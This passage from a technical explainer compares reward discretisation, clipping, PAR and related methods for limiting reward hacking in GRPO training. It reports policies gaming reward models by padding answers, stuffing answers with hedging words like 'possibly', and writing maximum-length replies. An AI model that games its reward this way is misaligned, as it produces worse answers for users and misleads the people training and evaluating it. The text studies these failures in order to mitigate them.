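$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta - d}{s}\right) - \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta - d}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\hat\sigma_1^2 + \hat\sigma_2^2}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The algorithm then forms groups in which this probability exceeds a second setting, $p^*$, for every pair. The lowest-scoring group gets the lowest whole-number reward, the next group gets one more, and so on.

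For Skywork V1, the team used $\Delta = 10$ and $p^* = 0.8$. If each score has an uncertainty of 1, scores of 2 and 10 have a 92% chance of being within 10 points of each other, so they share a group. Scores of 2 and 11 have only a 76% chance, so they get different rewards.

The extra scoring added 15% to the running time. Using from 3 to 12 dropout passes made almost no difference, which suggests that the results depend mostly on $\Delta$. Engineers have to choose $\Delta$ separately for each reward model, much like a cap. The team chose its values of $\Delta$ using only 13 handwritten prompts.

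Discretisation targets small scoring errors, while clipping targets large ones. The table gives GRPO advantages for the earlier batch with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 12, and for a group in which three plain answers score 2.0 and a padded one scores 2.3. PAR uses a reference score of 2, and discretisation uses $\Delta = 5$, $p^* = 0.6$ and an uncertainty of 1.

| Method | Exploit scoring 12 | Best honest answer, scoring 3 | Padded answer scoring 2.3 |
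|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | +1.71 | −0.34 | +1.73 |
| Hard cap of 3 | +0.90 | +0.90 | +1.73 |
| PAR | +1.38 | +0.39 | +1.73 |
| Discretisation | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0 |

Discretisation removes the padding bonus, which neither the cap nor PAR affects. But it puts the three honest answers in one group and the exploit in a higher one, so training penalises the honest answers equally and reinforces the exploit.

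Clipping also did little to reduce oversensitivity in measurements on real reward models. Viswanathan and colleagues compared four reward models on a benchmark of prompts with several correct answers. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores raised specificity by 1.8 points for Skywork V1 and lowered it for the other three. Discretisation raised specificity for all four. GRM improved the most, from 41.4% to 78.5%, but its discriminative ability fell from 97.0% to 82.6%.

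The benchmark's own accuracy measure, which requires every correct answer to outscore every wrong one, fell much further, from 99.0% to 74.5% for Skywork V1 and from 83.3% to 35.3% for GRM. Some correct and wrong answers evidently ended up in the same group.

### Training on discrete rewards

Viswanathan and colleagues then tested whether discretisation prevents a known exploit. They trained reward models on two datasets of answer pairs. Most preferences rewarded following instructions, but 10% in one dataset and 20% in the other rewarded hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They used these reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO.

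Under the original reward, instruction following improved at first and then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, the policy filled its answer to a riddle with the word "possibly". With discretised rewards, the policy hedged less and kept following instructions.

Clipping worked well with 10% hedging pairs and failed badly with 20%. The paper suggests that the clip weakened learning of the main goal instead of limiting the exploit. This makes sense if following instructions produces the largest score differences, because a clip cuts those first and leaves the smaller hedging bonus in place. This result is the best direct evidence that a clip can make a small, steady bias worse.

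The team also trained the same model with four public reward models, at two KL weights, and tested each policy on one instruction-following and two mathematics benchmarks. Discretising the original scores improved results in 10 of the 24 comparisons and made no significant difference in the other 14.

Significance required a difference of only one standard deviation across three runs. One Skywork V2 run with discretised rewards broke down on the harder mathematics benchmark, and such a failure widens the spread so much that even a large average loss doesn't count as significant. The real-model tests didn't include clipping, and all the training used one base model and GRPO. Viswanathan and colleagues warn that discretisation may slow learning and lower the best performance a policy can reach.

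In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared discrete and continuous rewards for an emotional-support chatbot. Their 72-billion-parameter reward model picked the preferred answer in 98% of their test pairs, but the policy soon learned to raise its score by writing answers of the maximum length.

The continuous reward was the probability that the policy's answer was better than a reference answer, which is essentially PAR's reward. The discrete reward was full if the answer was better and zero otherwise. The discrete reward did better than the continuous one and delayed overoptimisation, but the only evidence in the report is training curves from one task, with no figures for the size of the effect.

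In a separate test, comparing answers with a reference delayed overoptimisation but did not prevent it. It began after about 4,000 training samples when the reward was the probability of beating the reference answer, and after about 3,000 without a reference.

A yes-or-no reward of this kind is an extreme form of clipping. Every answer that beats the reference gets the same reward, whether it leads by 0.1 points or 10. This removes the incentive to build up a large score by adding text, but one paragraph of padding can still lift an answer from just below the reference to just above it, which earns the full reward.

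### What each method repairs

The table compares how each method handles four failures of a fixed cap. The last column refers to the grouping method, not to the yes-or-no reward.

| Failure of a fixed cap | PAR | Log-sigmoid | Min-max scaling | Discretisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The zero point varies between prompts | Repaired | Repaired | Remains, because all prompts share one range | Repaired, because it compares answers to the same prompt |
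| Small bonuses below the cap still count | Remains | Remains | Remains | Repaired for gaps well below Δ |
| Good and excellent answers tie | Partly repaired | Partly repaired | Repaired | Remains for gaps well below Δ |
| Bad and disastrous answers tie (with a lower limit) | Remains | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired for gaps well above Δ |

None of the methods helps when the reward model scores an exploit far above every honest answer. They all keep the order of the scores or turn some differences into ties, so the exploit never ranks below an honest answer. They also can't detect cheating that a pass-or-fail reward gives full marks.

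Rewarding each step of a solution is still a problem. PAR rewards are always positive, which favours extra steps, while log-sigmoid rewards are always negative, which favours skipping steps.
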